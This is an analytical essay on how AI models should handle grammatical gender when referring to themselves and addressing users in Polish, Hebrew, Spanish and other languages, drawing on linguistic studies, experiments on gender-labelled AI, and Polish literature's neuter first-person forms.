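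Gendered Innovations draws on the report to set out the argument. Three of the four best-known assistants of the time, Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana, were feminine in name, voice and personality. They were also always available, ready to help and submissive, so they reinforced the idea that an assistant should be a woman. Many assistants gave flirtatious or apologetic answers to sexual abuse. According to the argument, people who get used to harassing a feminine assistant may start to treat women the same way. The legal scholars Rachel Adams and Nóra Ní Loideain, whom Gendered Innovations cites, go further, arguing that such designs indirectly discriminate against women in breach of international human rights law.

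Companies replied that users prefer female voices, especially for support. Blakemore (2024), in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*, gives the same explanation for the default. The preference may be real, but people might have it because they expect women to do the helping, so it doesn't answer the objection.

Companies can reduce the problem without changing the assistant's gender. Alexa's later answer to a sexist insult, "I'm not sure what outcome you expect", is no longer flirtatious, though Gendered Innovations complains that it still doesn't object. *How Human Communication Influences Virtual Personal Assistants* (2021) compared Alice's answers to awkward questions in 2017 and 2020 and found that they had become more "modest" and less focused on gender, while Alice kept its name. But better answers to abuse don't remove the association between women and service. In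 Russian, the assistant can reinforce that association whenever it uses a feminine verb form to say it has done what the user asked.

Choosing the masculine raises a similar objection. People now ask assistants about law, medicine and programming, so an assistant that answers in the masculine makes the expert sound like a man. Research cited in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) found that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male, but that stressing abilities such as emotional support can reverse this. If that holds in Polish or Hebrew, readers may take masculine forms as confirmation that the assistant is male rather than as a neutral default.

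On this reasoning, a feminine expert would do more good than a masculine one. *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment built around that idea, using four videos of an AI finance coach with a male or female voice and high or low agency, meaning how far it made decisions without the user. The researchers suggest that the female coach with high agency could count as a more "feminist" design, because people stereotypically associate assertiveness and independent decisions with men, and note that few such assistants are on the market. A Polish assistant that wrote *znalazłam błąd w umowie* ("I found an error in the contract") would be the grammatical equivalent. However, the same assistant would also use feminine endings when booking tables and apologising for its mistakes.

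A developer who wants to avoid stereotypes therefore has no clear reason to choose one gender over the other, but does have a reason not to vary the gender by topic. An assistant that used feminine forms for beauty tips and masculine forms for physics would reinforce both stereotypes.

### How people treat an AI with a gender label

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri tested whether an assigned gender changes people's behaviour. They recruited 402 people in the United Kingdom in July 2023 to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 100. Participants also predicted their partner's choice, so the researchers could distinguish exploitation (defecting when you expect your partner to cooperate)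 from distrust (defecting because you expect your partner to defect).

After two practice rounds, each participant played once with each of eight partners. An icon and a line of text labelled each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. A computer actually made every partner's choice at random, so only the labels differed. The table gives Bazazi and colleagues' figures for the share of games in which participants cooperated.

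| Partner's label | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% |

Participants cooperated with a female AI nearly 15 percentage points more often than with a male one, and with female humans 23 points more often than with male humans. They cooperated with female AI about 7 points less often than with female humans. This last difference needs to be replicated, because chance alone would produce one that large about 4% of the time and it was the only significant result among four such comparisons.

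Participants' motives for defecting also differed by their partner's gender. Of those who defected against a female partner, human or AI, 48.6 per cent expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 18.4 per cent of those who defected against a male partner. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, stresses this exploitation of female-labelled AI. But fewer participants defected against female partners, and exploitation occurred in about 20 per cent of games with female partners, 19 per cent with partners of no gender and 11 per cent with male partners. The male label is the outlier, mainly because participants expected male partners to defect.

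These numbers are a reason for a developer to choose the feminine if the aim is cooperation and trust. They don't support the idea that the masculine is neutral, because people treated the male AI quite differently from the AI without a gender.

A verb ending might have a much weaker effect than these labels, which told participants their partner's gender and stayed on the screen throughout each game. According to a 2024 preprint by Bazazi and colleagues, the instructions also said that the bots had learned the game and then had to "identify" with a gender based on their experience. That invites people to think of the bot's gender as a fact about how it plays. A Polish speaker who reads *sprawdziłem* knows that grammar required some ending, and may be thinking about the file the assistant checked rather than its gender. Participants in a single anonymous game also have little else by which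 to judge their partner, while someone who uses an assistant for weeks learns how reliable it is.

Repetition could work in the other direction, since a regular user of a Polish assistant will read thousands of its gendered endings. A direct test would be easy to run. Polish participants could play the same game after reading one of three versions of a message from the AI, identical except that one used *sprawdziłem*, one used *sprawdziłam*, and one showed no gender. Bazazi and colleagues call for experiments that vary only the presence or absence of gender cues.

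### Self-reference on its own

Better evidence that self-reference alone can give an assistant a gender comes from Japan. Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024), in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, showed 201 people silent videos of text conversations with ChatGPT, which they called only "the AI". Each participant watched ten videos of the same scenario, in which a user asked for facts about Mount Fuji, the AI's taste in sushi, or a story about a day by the sea. Apart from small variations in wording, the ten videos differed only in the form of "I" that the assistant used. Participants then said whether the AI seemed feminine, masculine, a mixture of both or genderless.

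People's answers depended heavily on the pronoun. Most classed the AI as masculine when it used the rougher *ore*, as they had with *boku*, and as feminine when it used *atashi*. The standard *watashi*, written with its Chinese character, mostly made the AI seem mixed or genderless, though some people still found it feminine. The pronouns also suggested ages and backgrounds. With *washi* the AI seemed like an older man, and with *uchi* like a young woman from the provinces. The researchers set each persona with little more than an instruction to use that pronoun, so a developer could do it just as easily.

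A Polish or Hebrew ending probably has a smaller effect than a Japanese pronoun. Japanese has many words for "I" and speakers usually leave them out, so using *ore* at all is noticeable, and the researchers had told ChatGPT to put the pronoun in every reply. A Polish speaker has to use one of two common endings. Each participant also watched all ten versions, which makes the pronoun hard to overlook, and answered a direct question about gender. Two thirds of them had never used a chat AI, and regular users might react differently. Endings probably still have some effect, since gender is the main thing that *-łem* and *-łam* distinguish. It is less clear that readers who notice the ending would trust the assistant less or exploit it more, which Fujii and colleagues did not measure.

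### Letting users or companies choose

A developer can make the assistant's gender a setting that stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. This keeps the consistency of a fixed gender without imposing the same one on everyone.

Companies that build on another firm's model already choose a gender for the voice. Yandex Cloud's *List of voices*, a catalogue for businesses that build voice agents, marks each voice as male or female, including *naomi*, a female Hebrew voice. A business that picks *naomi* also needs feminine verb forms in the text. If one program writes the words and another reads them aloud, the first must receive the business's choice of voice. Otherwise a female voice may say *ani bodek*, the masculine "I am checking". The safest arrangement is a single setting that controls both the voice and the verb endings.

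Users can have the choice as well. Sber's customers can pick among its three characters, and the company plans to let people customise the assistant's timbre and manner of speech, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence is becoming even more human* (2025). In a text assistant, the equivalent could be a menu option or a request, such as asking it in Polish to write about itself in the feminine. The assistant shouldn't treat the user's own feminine verbs as such a request, because it would then be mirroring the user's gender.

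If the gender setting changes mid-conversation, the assistant may return to the old endings because its earlier replies still contain them. Software can reduce this risk by repeating the current setting to the model before every reply.

Letting users choose the assistant's gender doesn't remove the objections about stereotypes. Many people never change a default, so the developer still decides what most users hear. If most of those who do change it choose a woman's voice, the result could look much like the market that UNESCO criticised. Karpus, quoted in the Trinity College Dublin announcement, says designers face a dilemma because human-like features can encourage people to cooperate with AI but can also carry over their gender biases. Offering a gender setting leaves part of that dilemma to the user.

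The developer also has to decide whose choice prevails. If a bank has named its assistant Oleg and given it a man's voice, the bank can reasonably refuse a customer's request for feminine verb forms, because they would recreate the mismatch that the setting was meant to prevent. If a text assistant has no name or voice that would conflict with the user's choice, it can use the forms the user asks for.

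## The case for an assistant that avoids gendering itself

An assistant can avoid choosing between the masculine and the feminine by wording every sentence about itself so that neither appears. In Polish, it can write *widzę błąd* ("I see an error"), which is the same for every speaker, instead of the masculine *znalazłem błąd* or the feminine *znalazłam błąd* ("I found an error").

The main argument for avoiding gendered forms is honesty. Polish speakers normally use the forms that match their own gender, so someone who reads *znalazłam* ("I found") from an unknown writer will conclude that a woman wrote it. If an assistant wrote it, that conclusion is false. The masculine form, *znalazłem*, would mislead readers in the same way, so a developer can't solve the problem by choosing one of the two.

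It is harder to argue that a gendered ending makes the assistant's sentence false. A user who answers *nieprawda* ("that's not true") to *znalazłam błąd* ("I found an error", with a feminine ending) is disputing the error, not the assistant's gender. Most users also know that they are talking to a program and that Polish requires some gendered ending here. But a true sentence can still mislead. In Fujii and colleagues' study, a pronoun alone made ChatGPT seem masculine or feminine to viewers.

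Avoiding gendered forms also spares the developer from choosing between the stereotypes of an obedient feminine assistant and a knowledgeable masculine one. Ungendered wording can't clash with the gender of a voice, so the same replies would suit all of ChatGPT's voices, and a deliberately ambiguous voice such as Q could stay ambiguous in Polish.

Avoiding gendered forms is hard work for people because they have to plan each sentence before they start it. Still, *Nijaki/neutralny rodzaj gramatyczny w wybranych polskich tekstach literackich* (Skłym, 2024), a master's thesis on the neuter in Polish literature, cites a survey of more than 3,000 Polish-speaking non-binary people in which over half used this method. An assistant can do the same without tiring, and it can redraft a sentence before the user sees it. It also has less to say about itself than a person does, and a recipe or an explanation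 of tax law may not use the first person at all.

### Rewording one sentence at a time

Changing the tense is the simplest technique, but the right tense depends on the language. Polish marks gender in the past tense and hardly ever in the present, so an assistant can often write "I see" where it would otherwise write "I found". Polish speakers sometimes tell whole stories in the present tense. Skłym's example is *idę wczoraj drogą i nagle widzę X*, "I'm walking down the road yesterday and suddenly I see X". But the present can mislead in a report on finished work. *Usuwam plik* means "I am deleting the file", and a user who reads it in place of *usunąłem plik* or *usunęłam plik*, "I deleted the file", may think there is still time to stop the deletion.

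Hebrew needs the opposite change, because its present tense shows the speaker's gender and its past and future do not. A general instruction to prefer the present tense, though helpful in Polish, would therefore make the assistant gender itself more often in Hebrew.

In Spanish, whether a participle shows the speaker's gender depends more on the helping verb than on the tense. After *estar*, "to be", the participle changes with gender, so "I was mistaken" is either *estaba equivocado* or *estaba equivocada*. After *haber*, "to have", the participle has only one form, so any speaker can say *me había equivocado*, "I had made a mistake".

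Impersonal constructions leave out the person who acts. Polish has a special past-tense ending for them, as in *sprawdzono odpowiedź*, "someone checked the answer". Spanish uses *se*, as in *se comprobó la respuesta*. Fixed impersonal words can also replace common gendered phrases. In Hebrew, *efshar*, "it is possible", can replace *ani yakhol* or *ani yekhola*, "I can". In Polish, *trzeba to sprawdzić*, "that needs checking", can replace *powinienem to sprawdzić* or *powinnam to sprawdzić*, "I should check that". But then the user can't tell whether the assistant will check it or expects the user to.

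In a passive sentence, the participle agrees with the grammatical subject rather than the speaker. In *plik został sprawdzony*, "the file was checked", it is masculine because *plik*, "file", is. Adding *przeze mnie*, "by me", shows who checked the file but makes the sentence stiff. Dropping the helping verb produces a natural short report, as in *Plik sprawdzony, błąd poprawiony*, "File checked, error corrected". This style would suit an assistant's reports on finished tasks.

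Nouns can replace gendered verbs and adjectives. *Mój błąd*, "my mistake", can stand in for "I was wrong", and the possessive *mój* agrees with *błąd*, not with the speaker. An assistant can say it is certain with *mam pewność*, "I have certainty", instead of *jestem pewien* or *jestem pewna*. In Hebrew, *le-da'ati*, "in my opinion", can replace *ani khoshev* or *ani khoshevet*, "I think". A verb can also replace a noun. Skłym gives *studiuję*, "I study", for *jestem studentem* or *jestem studentką*, "I am a student".

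Many Spanish adjectives don't vary with gender, including *responsable*, "responsible", *capaz*, "able", and *consciente*, "aware", so an assistant can write *soy responsable del error*, "I am responsible for the error". Polish has almost no such adjectives, so speakers turn to adverbs, as in *przykro mi*, "I'm sorry", literally "it is unpleasant to me". Hebrew *tsar li* works similarly.

The table applies these techniques to "I checked and I was wrong".

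| Language | Rewording | Word for word | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | *Po sprawdzeniu widzę, że moja odpowiedź była błędna.* | after checking see-I that my answer was wrong | very little |
| Polish | *Sprawdzono odpowiedź i znaleziono błąd.* | someone-checked answer and someone-found error | who checked, and whose error it was |
| Hebrew | *Badakti ve-ta'iti.* | checked-I and-erred-I | nothing |
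| Hebrew | *Ha-tshuva nivdeka ve-nimtse'a shguya.* | the-answer was-checked and-was-found wrong | who checked, and whose answer it was |
| Spanish | *Lo he comprobado y me había equivocado.* | it have-I checked and myself had-I mistaken | nothing |
| Spanish | *Se comprobó la respuesta y había un error.* | one checked the answer and there-was an error | who checked, and whose error it was |

### Who made the mistake

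In Hebrew and Spanish, an assistant can admit this error as directly as in English. Polish is harder because both verbs are in the past tense. The impersonal version is good Polish, but like "mistakes were made", it leaves unclear whether the assistant accepts the error as its own or thinks the user's figures caused it.

The first Polish version in the table avoids this by saying that "my answer" was wrong, which keeps the responsibility with the assistant. The words for "was wrong", *była błędna*, are feminine only because they agree with the feminine noun *odpowiedź*, "answer". A developer who wants an assistant to avoid gendering itself should therefore have it use "my" instead of impersonal sentences whenever it reports its own mistakes.

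This doesn't work for every sentence. Suppose the assistant ignored a user's instruction. *Zignorowałem polecenie* or *zignorowałam polecenie*, "I ignored the instruction", is a plain admission. *Moja odpowiedź nie uwzględniała polecenia*, "my answer did not take the instruction into account", shows no gender, but it describes the answer rather than what the assistant did. The problem is worse when several people and programs work on the same files, since *usunięto trzy pliki*, "three files were deleted", doesn't show which of them deleted the files.

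Skłym finds the same drawback when people avoid gendered forms. Those who do so consistently end up with convoluted, ambiguous sentences and can seem to have little control over their own actions, as when "I did" becomes *zdarzyło mi się robić*, roughly "it happened to me to do". Skłym thinks avoidance works best when used sparingly, alongside other methods. So although rewording takes an assistant very little effort, it can make the text much harder to follow, especially in long reports of what the assistant has done.

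### Telling a model to be neutral

*Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?* (Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner, 2025) tested whether a one-line instruction is enough to make language models avoid gendering the first person in translation. It used the same 196 Amazon reviews as the earlier comparison of human and machine translators. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B and Mistral Large translated each review into Croatian and Russian, twice into each language, for a total of 2,352 translations. One prompt only asked for a translation, and the other added "using gender neutral form for the first person".

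Linguists with native-level Croatian or Russian then labelled each translation by the gender of the customer's "I" and noted any related mistakes. They counted a translation as free of gender bias if the "I" showed no gender or appeared in both masculine and feminine forms.

With the plain prompt, masculine forms dominated. GPT-4o mini also used fewer double forms than the older GPT-3.5, so newer models aren't necessarily more neutral by default. The second prompt reduced the bias for every model in both languages. GPT-4o mini changed the most, though about 20 per cent of its translations still used only one gender, usually the masculine. Mistral Large kept many feminine forms, which almost disappeared from the other two models' output. Popović and colleagues show the other shares in charts, without exact figures.

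Nearly all of the improvement came from double forms. The models hardly ever reworded a sentence successfully, and the share of translations with no gendered "I" barely changed. More than 95 per cent of the translations without one came from reviews that had no past-tense verb or adjective about the customer. In the few successful rewordings, "I would recommend" became "I recommend" and "I am annoyed" became "it makes me nervous". The first change makes the tone slightly less tentative.

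The neutral prompt also produced many mistakes, and the share of fully correct double forms remained fairly low. Some of the errors were:

- **The wrong tense.** A Croatian translation had *upravo dobijem svoj*, "I just get mine", for "I just received mine".
- **Mixed forms.** Some reviews began with a double form and then slipped into the masculine, as in *dobio/la*, "received", followed by *ljut*, "angry".
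- **Invented endings.** One Russian translation had *propustil(ya)* for "I missed", with the pronoun *ya*, "I", in the place of a feminine ending.
- **A borrowed "they".** Another wrote *ya (oni)*, "I (they)", apparently in imitation of English.
- **Double forms for the wrong thing.** A Croatian translation used *svoj/u* for "mine", although that word agrees with the product. In a Russian one, a child who was plainly "he" got the double form *byl(a)*, "was".

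This result is discouraging for anyone relying on a short prompt, but it doesn't show that avoidance is impossible. A translator has to convey what the customer wrote, such as "I just received mine and I'm upset", and Popović and colleagues think this is rarely possible in Croatian or Russian without gendered words or awkward style. But an assistant composes its own sentences, so it can report that a parcel has arrived without saying how it feels about that. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

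The prompt was also vague. It asked for a "gender neutral form", and the models mostly produced double forms. These make sense for a customer who may be a woman or a man, but they are a strange choice for an assistant referring to itself, because both genders in *sprawdziłem/am* ("I checked") are wrong. Double forms are also awkward to read aloud.

Popović and colleagues recommend giving the model examples of the forms it should use, and telling it not to use the neuter, the plural or other tenses. The examples would help an assistant too, but the ban on other tenses would not, since switching to the present tense is one of the main ways to avoid gender in Polish. A developer who wants neutral rewording has to write examples of it for each language. The instruction should apply only when "I" refers to the assistant. If a user asks for a letter of complaint, for example, the "I" in the letter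 refers to the user.

### A neuter "I"

GPT-4o mini sometimes wrote the whole review in the neuter, especially in Croatian. One Russian translation had *ya bylo tak vzvolnovano*, "I was so excited". Popović and colleagues count this as an error even though the forms are grammatical, because speakers don't use the neuter "I" outside some Russian fairy tales. The neuter is therefore wrong for a customer who has bought something for her child, but it is less obviously wrong for an assistant.

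In Polish the neuter past tense ends in *-ło*, as in *dziecko zrobiło*, "the child did". Adding *-m* for "I" gives *zrobiłom*, "I did". An assistant that used the neuter would write *Sprawdziłom i myliłom się* for "I checked and I was wrong", and *jestem gotowe* for "I am ready". This doesn't work in Hebrew, which has no neuter, or in Spanish, which has no neuter forms for a speaker to use.

Using the neuter is different from avoiding gender. The organisers of the non-binary survey, whom Skłym quotes, point out that the neuter is itself a gendered form, on a par with the masculine and the feminine. An assistant that writes *sprawdziłom* marks a gender in every past-tense verb, but it can use ordinary sentences and take responsibility plainly. *Zignorowałom polecenie*, "I ignored the instruction", is as clear an admission as the masculine or feminine form.

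Żmigrodzka's *Nowe zastosowania form czasownikowych 1. i 2. os. lp. rodzaju nijakiego* places first- and second-person neuter forms among the least common in the Polish verb system and notes that they are absent from the available text corpora. Skłym's word processor underlined the neuter *zalogowałom się* ("I logged in") as a mistake. A model trained on ordinary Polish will have seen few examples of the neuter "I", so a developer would probably have to add some to keep the model from reverting to the masculine *-łem* or feminine *-łam*.

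For a long time, Polish writers used these forms mainly to address things or let them speak. The oldest case that Skłym knows of is in Jakub Wujek's 1594 Bible translation, where Jesus reproaches the city of Jerusalem with *a nie chciałoś*, "and you would not". In Henryk Sienkiewicz's story *Za chlebem* (1880), a homesick emigrant hears the sun say of his village, *Byłom w Lipińcach*, "I have been in Lipińce". In a novel by Ignacy Karpowicz, a fortune cookie says *zatrułom cały świat*, "I have poisoned the whole world". The linguist Marek Łaziński concluded in 2006 that the first-person forms were possible only as a poetic way of giving things a voice. Żmigrodzka argues that his conclusion no longer holds for newer texts.

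Some of those texts are about machines and software. The earliest extended example that Skłym found is Stanisław Lem's *Maska* ("The Mask", 1976), whose narrator is a machine programmed to kill a scholar. It describes its assembly in the neuter, with verbs such as *leżałom*, "I lay", and *dotknęłom*, "I touched". Then it steps into a ballroom, feels a rush of gender and changes to the feminine within a sentence, with *uczułam*, "I felt". It says that language entered it "together with gender".

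The machine keeps the feminine to the end, even after it sheds its human body and emerges as a metal insect. Skłym therefore warns against reading the story as a simple contrast between gendered humans and neuter machines. Lem also softened the neuter by moving the *-m* to another word, as in *kiedym mogło*, "when I could", so that the verb itself looks familiar. This old-fashioned device fits the story's style, but it wouldn't suit an assistant writing about everyday subjects such as spreadsheets.

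The characters in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* are more like an AI assistant, since they are conscious software without bodies. In the 2015 Polish translation, they use the neuter for themselves, as in *Wygrałom!* ("I won!"). Żmigrodzka thinks the neuter forms for "I" and "you" work very well there. The third person causes problems because the characters are also called by nouns such as the feminine *sierota* ("orphan") and the masculine *obywatel* ("citizen"), and the verbs change gender to match. An assistant talking about itself would mostly avoid this problem because it says "I".

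Jacek Dukaj went further in his novel *Perfekcyjna niedoskonałość* ("Perfect Imperfection", 2004) and invented a new grammatical gender. He used it for post-human characters, minds that exist as data and can appear as a man, a woman or nothing at all. Its verb endings and pronoun contain a *u*, as in *robiłum* ("I did"), *robiłuś* ("you did") and the pronoun *onu*. Dukaj left the nouns masculine, but readers who adopted the system for themselves later added matching noun forms. For an assistant, *sprawdziłum* ("I checked") would be a fully reformed form because its ending is invented, whereas *sprawdziłom* only uses an existing ending in a new way.

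Today most people who say *zrobiłom* in earnest are non-binary. In the 2024 survey, 45.9 per cent of respondents used the neuter, up from 25.4 per cent in 2021, although the share had been slightly higher in 2023. Respondents could name several forms, and most also used masculine or feminine ones. Skłym, who is also non-binary, wrote the thesis in the neuter, which shows that the form can be used for more than a hundred pages of ordinary academic prose.

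Critics of the neuter object that it makes a person sound like a thing or a child. Żmigrodzka reports this complaint from online forums for transgender people and largely agrees with it. Skłym's survey of neuter nouns helps explain why. For example, nouns ending in *-dło* usually name tools, such as *liczydło* ("abacus"), and are insulting when they refer to people, such as *popychadło*, someone everybody pushes around. But in literary characters, Skłym found contempt only where others described someone in the neuter, not where characters used it in the first person or were addressed in it.

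Much of this objection fails for an assistant, because sounding like a thing, though degrading for a person, is roughly accurate for a program. In 2016 Żmigrodzka predicted that the forms would never become common, because people had no need for them in communication. Assistants, which constantly write in the first person, have since created that need.

The same point weakens the case for Dukaj's forms. Żmigrodzka prefers them for people because they have no insulting associations, even though they look stranger. An assistant needs that protection less, so it has less reason to use the stranger forms.

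The fairy-tale objection is harder to answer. A sun that says *byłom* is charming in a story, but a bank's assistant that says *sprawdziłom pani saldo*, "I checked your balance, madam", could seem whimsical or wrong. Some fictional associations are also unfortunate for an AI company. Lem's narrator is an assassin, and in Marcin Szczygielski's children's novel *Omega* (2009), the character who says *nie podjęłom decyzji*, "I haven't made a decision", turns out to be part of a computer game that wants to steal the heroine's identity.

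An assistant's use of the neuter also poses a risk for people who already use it. Some readers would take an assistant's *sprawdziłom* as a claim to be non-binary, which is a human identity and not the same as having no gender. Others might associate the form with machines, which would strengthen the complaint that non-binary speakers have to answer. Hearing the neuter every day might instead make it sound normal from anyone. Neither Skłym nor Żmigrodzka tested how readers react to it, so a developer would be guessing. Offering the neuter as a setting, with neutral rewording as the default, would let users who like it choose it without surprising everyone else.

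## The case for addressing everyone in the masculine, and the experiments that test it

The simplest rule for addressing users is to use the generic masculine for everyone, so that an assistant writing in Spanish asks *¿Estás listo?* ("are you ready?") whoever the user is. Many speakers regard this as ordinary grammar that implies nothing about the user, but others hear it as addressing a man.

### The grammarians' argument

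The Royal Spanish Academy (RAE), which publishes a standard dictionary and grammar of Spanish, defended the generic masculine in its *Informe de la Real Academia Española sobre el uso del lenguaje inclusivo* (2020). Spain's deputy prime minister had asked it to examine the language of the constitution. The report's main claim is that the masculine is the unmarked gender. A marked form specifies something that the unmarked form leaves open, as "lioness" does compared with "lion". On this view, *las pasajeras* means that the passengers are women, while *los pasajeros del avión* means the plane's passengers, including the women, whatever the mix of sexes.

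The academy's best evidence is grammatical agreement. A man and a woman who are friends are *amigos*, and if they live together they live *juntos*, both masculine plural. The same rule applies to things. The constitution requires that a trade union's *estructura* (feminine) and *funcionamiento* (masculine) be *democráticos*. Neither has a sex, so the masculine ending can't indicate one. *Nadie*, "nobody", also takes masculine adjectives and participles. The academy concludes that the masculine is a default, used when a word needs a gender and nothing else determines it.

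A position paper published with the report explains how one form can have two meanings. *Niño* can mean "child", as opposed to a baby or an adolescent, or "boy", as opposed to *niña*. Context normally shows which meaning the speaker intends, as it does for any word with several meanings. The academy also rejects the idea that the general meaning is a relic of patriarchy. It argues that the general meaning came first, and that the male one arose only when speakers created a separate feminine. *Elefante*, for example, covered elephants of both sexes in the academy's dictionary until the 2014 edition added *elefanta*.

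The practical argument for the masculine is that it is shorter, because speakers who name both sexes everywhere have to repeat the nouns and everything that agrees with them. The academy's example is *Los profesores premiados están convocados*, "the prize-winning teachers are invited to attend", which becomes *Los profesores y las profesoras premiados y premiadas están convocados y convocadas*. The academy accepts that double forms are grammatical and can be courteous, but recommends using them sparingly. It warns that if a school always writes *profesores y profesoras*, readers may start to take *profesores* alone to mean only the men.

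The academy still holds this position. When the governing body of Spain's Congress adopted language recommendations in December 2023, it said it had taken the 2020 report into account. RAE (2024) responded with a note warning that readers might wrongly think the recommendations fully matched the academy's views.

The generic masculine has further advantages for an assistant. Its sentences are short and work equally well on a screen and aloud, and every speaker already knows it. The assistant doesn't have to guess a user's gender from a name or a topic, so it can't guess from a stereotype. As with a fixed masculine for self-reference, annotators could check the rule easily and developers would have little to change.

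Brevity is a reason to avoid *listo/a*, but not to use the masculine for a user who has said she is a woman, because *lista* is as long as *listo*.

### From "the citizens" to "you"

Most of the academy's examples are about groups or people the writer has not identified. It is more cautious about singular nouns, because a masculine singular includes women only in some contexts. The table gives some of the academy's examples.

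| Spanish | English | Who the masculine covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Todos los españoles son iguales ante la ley* | All Spaniards are equal before the law | men and women |
| *El detenido deberá ser puesto en libertad* | The detainee must be released | any detainee |
| *El detenido se negó a declarar* | The detainee refused to testify | one man |
| *Ayer me entrevisté con el alcalde* | Yesterday I met the mayor | one man |

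The difference is whether the phrase refers to a particular person. A law about "the detainee" applies to anyone detained, but someone who met *el alcalde* yesterday met a man. "You" in a conversation also refers to a particular person, so the academy's own distinction seems to count against calling a woman *listo*.

The comparison isn't exact, because *detenido* and *alcalde* are nouns here, while *listo* is an adjective that agrees with an unspoken "you". A defender of the masculine could also point out that an assistant often doesn't know who is reading. The adjective still needs a gender, so the assistant uses the default, as it would after *nadie*. On this reading, "you" means roughly "whoever is using this program".

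That is plausible for a login page that shows *Bienvenido*, "welcome", to all its visitors, but less plausible for a reply to one person's account of a bad day at work. If the user has written *estoy cansada*, "I'm tired", with a feminine ending, the defence fails because the assistant now knows which gender the user uses, and answering *estás cansado* would be a gender mistake.

*The effect of language on performance* (Kricheli-Katz and Regev, 2021) cites the Academy of the Hebrew Language for the rule that a writer uses the masculine when the recipient's gender is unknown. An assistant that writes *ata mukhan?* ("are you ready?") to a stranger therefore follows established Hebrew usage. But an opinion piece in The Forward, *Hebrew Needs 'You' To Be Gender-Neutral*, calls claims that the masculine is neutral "dubious at best" and says it makes women invisible for men's convenience.

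The generic masculine has limits in Polish. A website can show every visitor the masculine *zostałeś wylogowany* ("you have been logged out"), and most women will recognise it as a stock message. But the polite *Czy jest pan gotowy?* literally means "Is the gentleman ready?", and it is hard to see how *pan* ("sir") could cover a woman. A developer who wants to address everyone in the masculine in Polish would therefore have to use the informal "you", which may be too familiar for a bank or a doctor's surgery.

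### Whom readers picture

Psychologists can test the academy's claim about meaning. If a masculine plural leaves sex open, readers should find it as easy to learn that the people it refers to are women as that they are men.

*Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008) tested this in French, German and English. Participants read a sentence about a group, such as "The spies came out", and then a second sentence that revealed the gender of one or more members with a phrase such as "one of the women". They judged whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first. The French and German versions used masculine plurals for the group.

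French and German participants took longer to accept the continuation when it mentioned women, even when the group had a stereotypically feminine occupation such as beautician or dressmaker, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society.

When pupils are asked to draw a judge or a scientist, most draw a man. The academy attributes this to social memory, since men have held most of those jobs, and not to grammatical gender. But social memory should make readers expect women among beauticians. If readers are still slower to accept women there, the masculine noun is the more likely cause.

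Readers can still understand the generic masculine. Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2009) list three ways to interpret a masculine form in a language such as French: as an arbitrary category, as it is for objects; as meaning males; or as covering both sexes. The academy describes what the form can mean, and the experiment measures how easily readers arrive at that meaning. A reader who first thinks of men and then corrects the impression has understood the sentence, though with some extra effort.

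The academy could also answer that French differs from Spanish. Its report notes that *los reyes* can mean a king and queen together, whereas the French *les rois* means only kings, so Spanish masculines may include women more readily. *Is There a Woman in Los Candidatos?* (2025) compares Spanish masculine forms with double forms and other alternatives in a job recruitment setting.

All these experiments concern people the reader doesn't know, so they are more relevant to how an assistant writes about engineers or job candidates than to how it addresses its user. A woman who reads *¿Estás listo?* already knows who "you" is. If the masculine affects her, it must be in some other way, perhaps by making her feel that the writer had someone else in mind.

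### Questionnaires and maths tests

Studies of address itself come mainly from Israel, where Hebrew marks the reader's gender on imperatives. "Write" is *ktov* to a man and *kitvi* to a woman, so a writer has to choose a gender even for a one-word instruction.

Vainapel, Shamir and colleagues, in *The dark side of gendered language* (2015), gave people a questionnaire about their academic motivation, worded either in the masculine throughout or with double forms such as "he or she". According to Kricheli-Katz and Regev's summary, women who answered the masculine version reported less interest in learning for its own sake and valued their studies less. The masculine wording may have affected the women's motivation, or it may have affected only their answers, since a woman may find it harder to agree with a statement such as "I enjoy difficult material" when the verb is masculine. For an assistant,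 this matters most when it conducts surveys or asks users to rate their own mood or ability.

Kricheli-Katz and Regev measured performance instead. They gave 963 adults from a panel representative of the Israeli population six maths questions from old university entrance exams, online and without a time limit. The instructions addressed each participant in either the masculine or the feminine singular, chosen at random, so some women were addressed in the masculine and some men in the feminine. The main analysis covered the 759 participants who were born in Israel and spoke Hebrew natively.

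Two further experiments, with 680 and 674 participants, used other tasks. One was a reading comprehension test about empathy, on which people expect women to do better. In the other, participants had 60 seconds to write words beginning with successive letters of the alphabet, and their score was the total number of letters they wrote.

| Task | Participants | Masculine instructions | Feminine instructions |
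|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct answers | Women | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Maths, correct answers | Men | 70.1% | 64.0% |
| Empathy text, score | Women | 56.6 | 51.0 |
| Word task, letters | Women | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Word task, letters | Men | 38.2 | 41.2 |

Women scored five percentage points higher in maths with feminine instructions than with masculine ones. That is about a third of one question, or a sixth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). Women scored about 15 points below men when everyone received masculine instructions, and about 10 points below when women received feminine instructions and men masculine ones. The paper's headline result is this one-third reduction in the gap.

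The evidence that women improved is weaker than that headline suggests. If the form of address had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time by the paper's simplest test, and about 13 per cent in its basic regression. Researchers usually look for less than 5 per cent. The evidence on effort is a little stronger. Among participants who answered every question, women spent 1.18 minutes longer on the test when the instructions addressed them in the feminine, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

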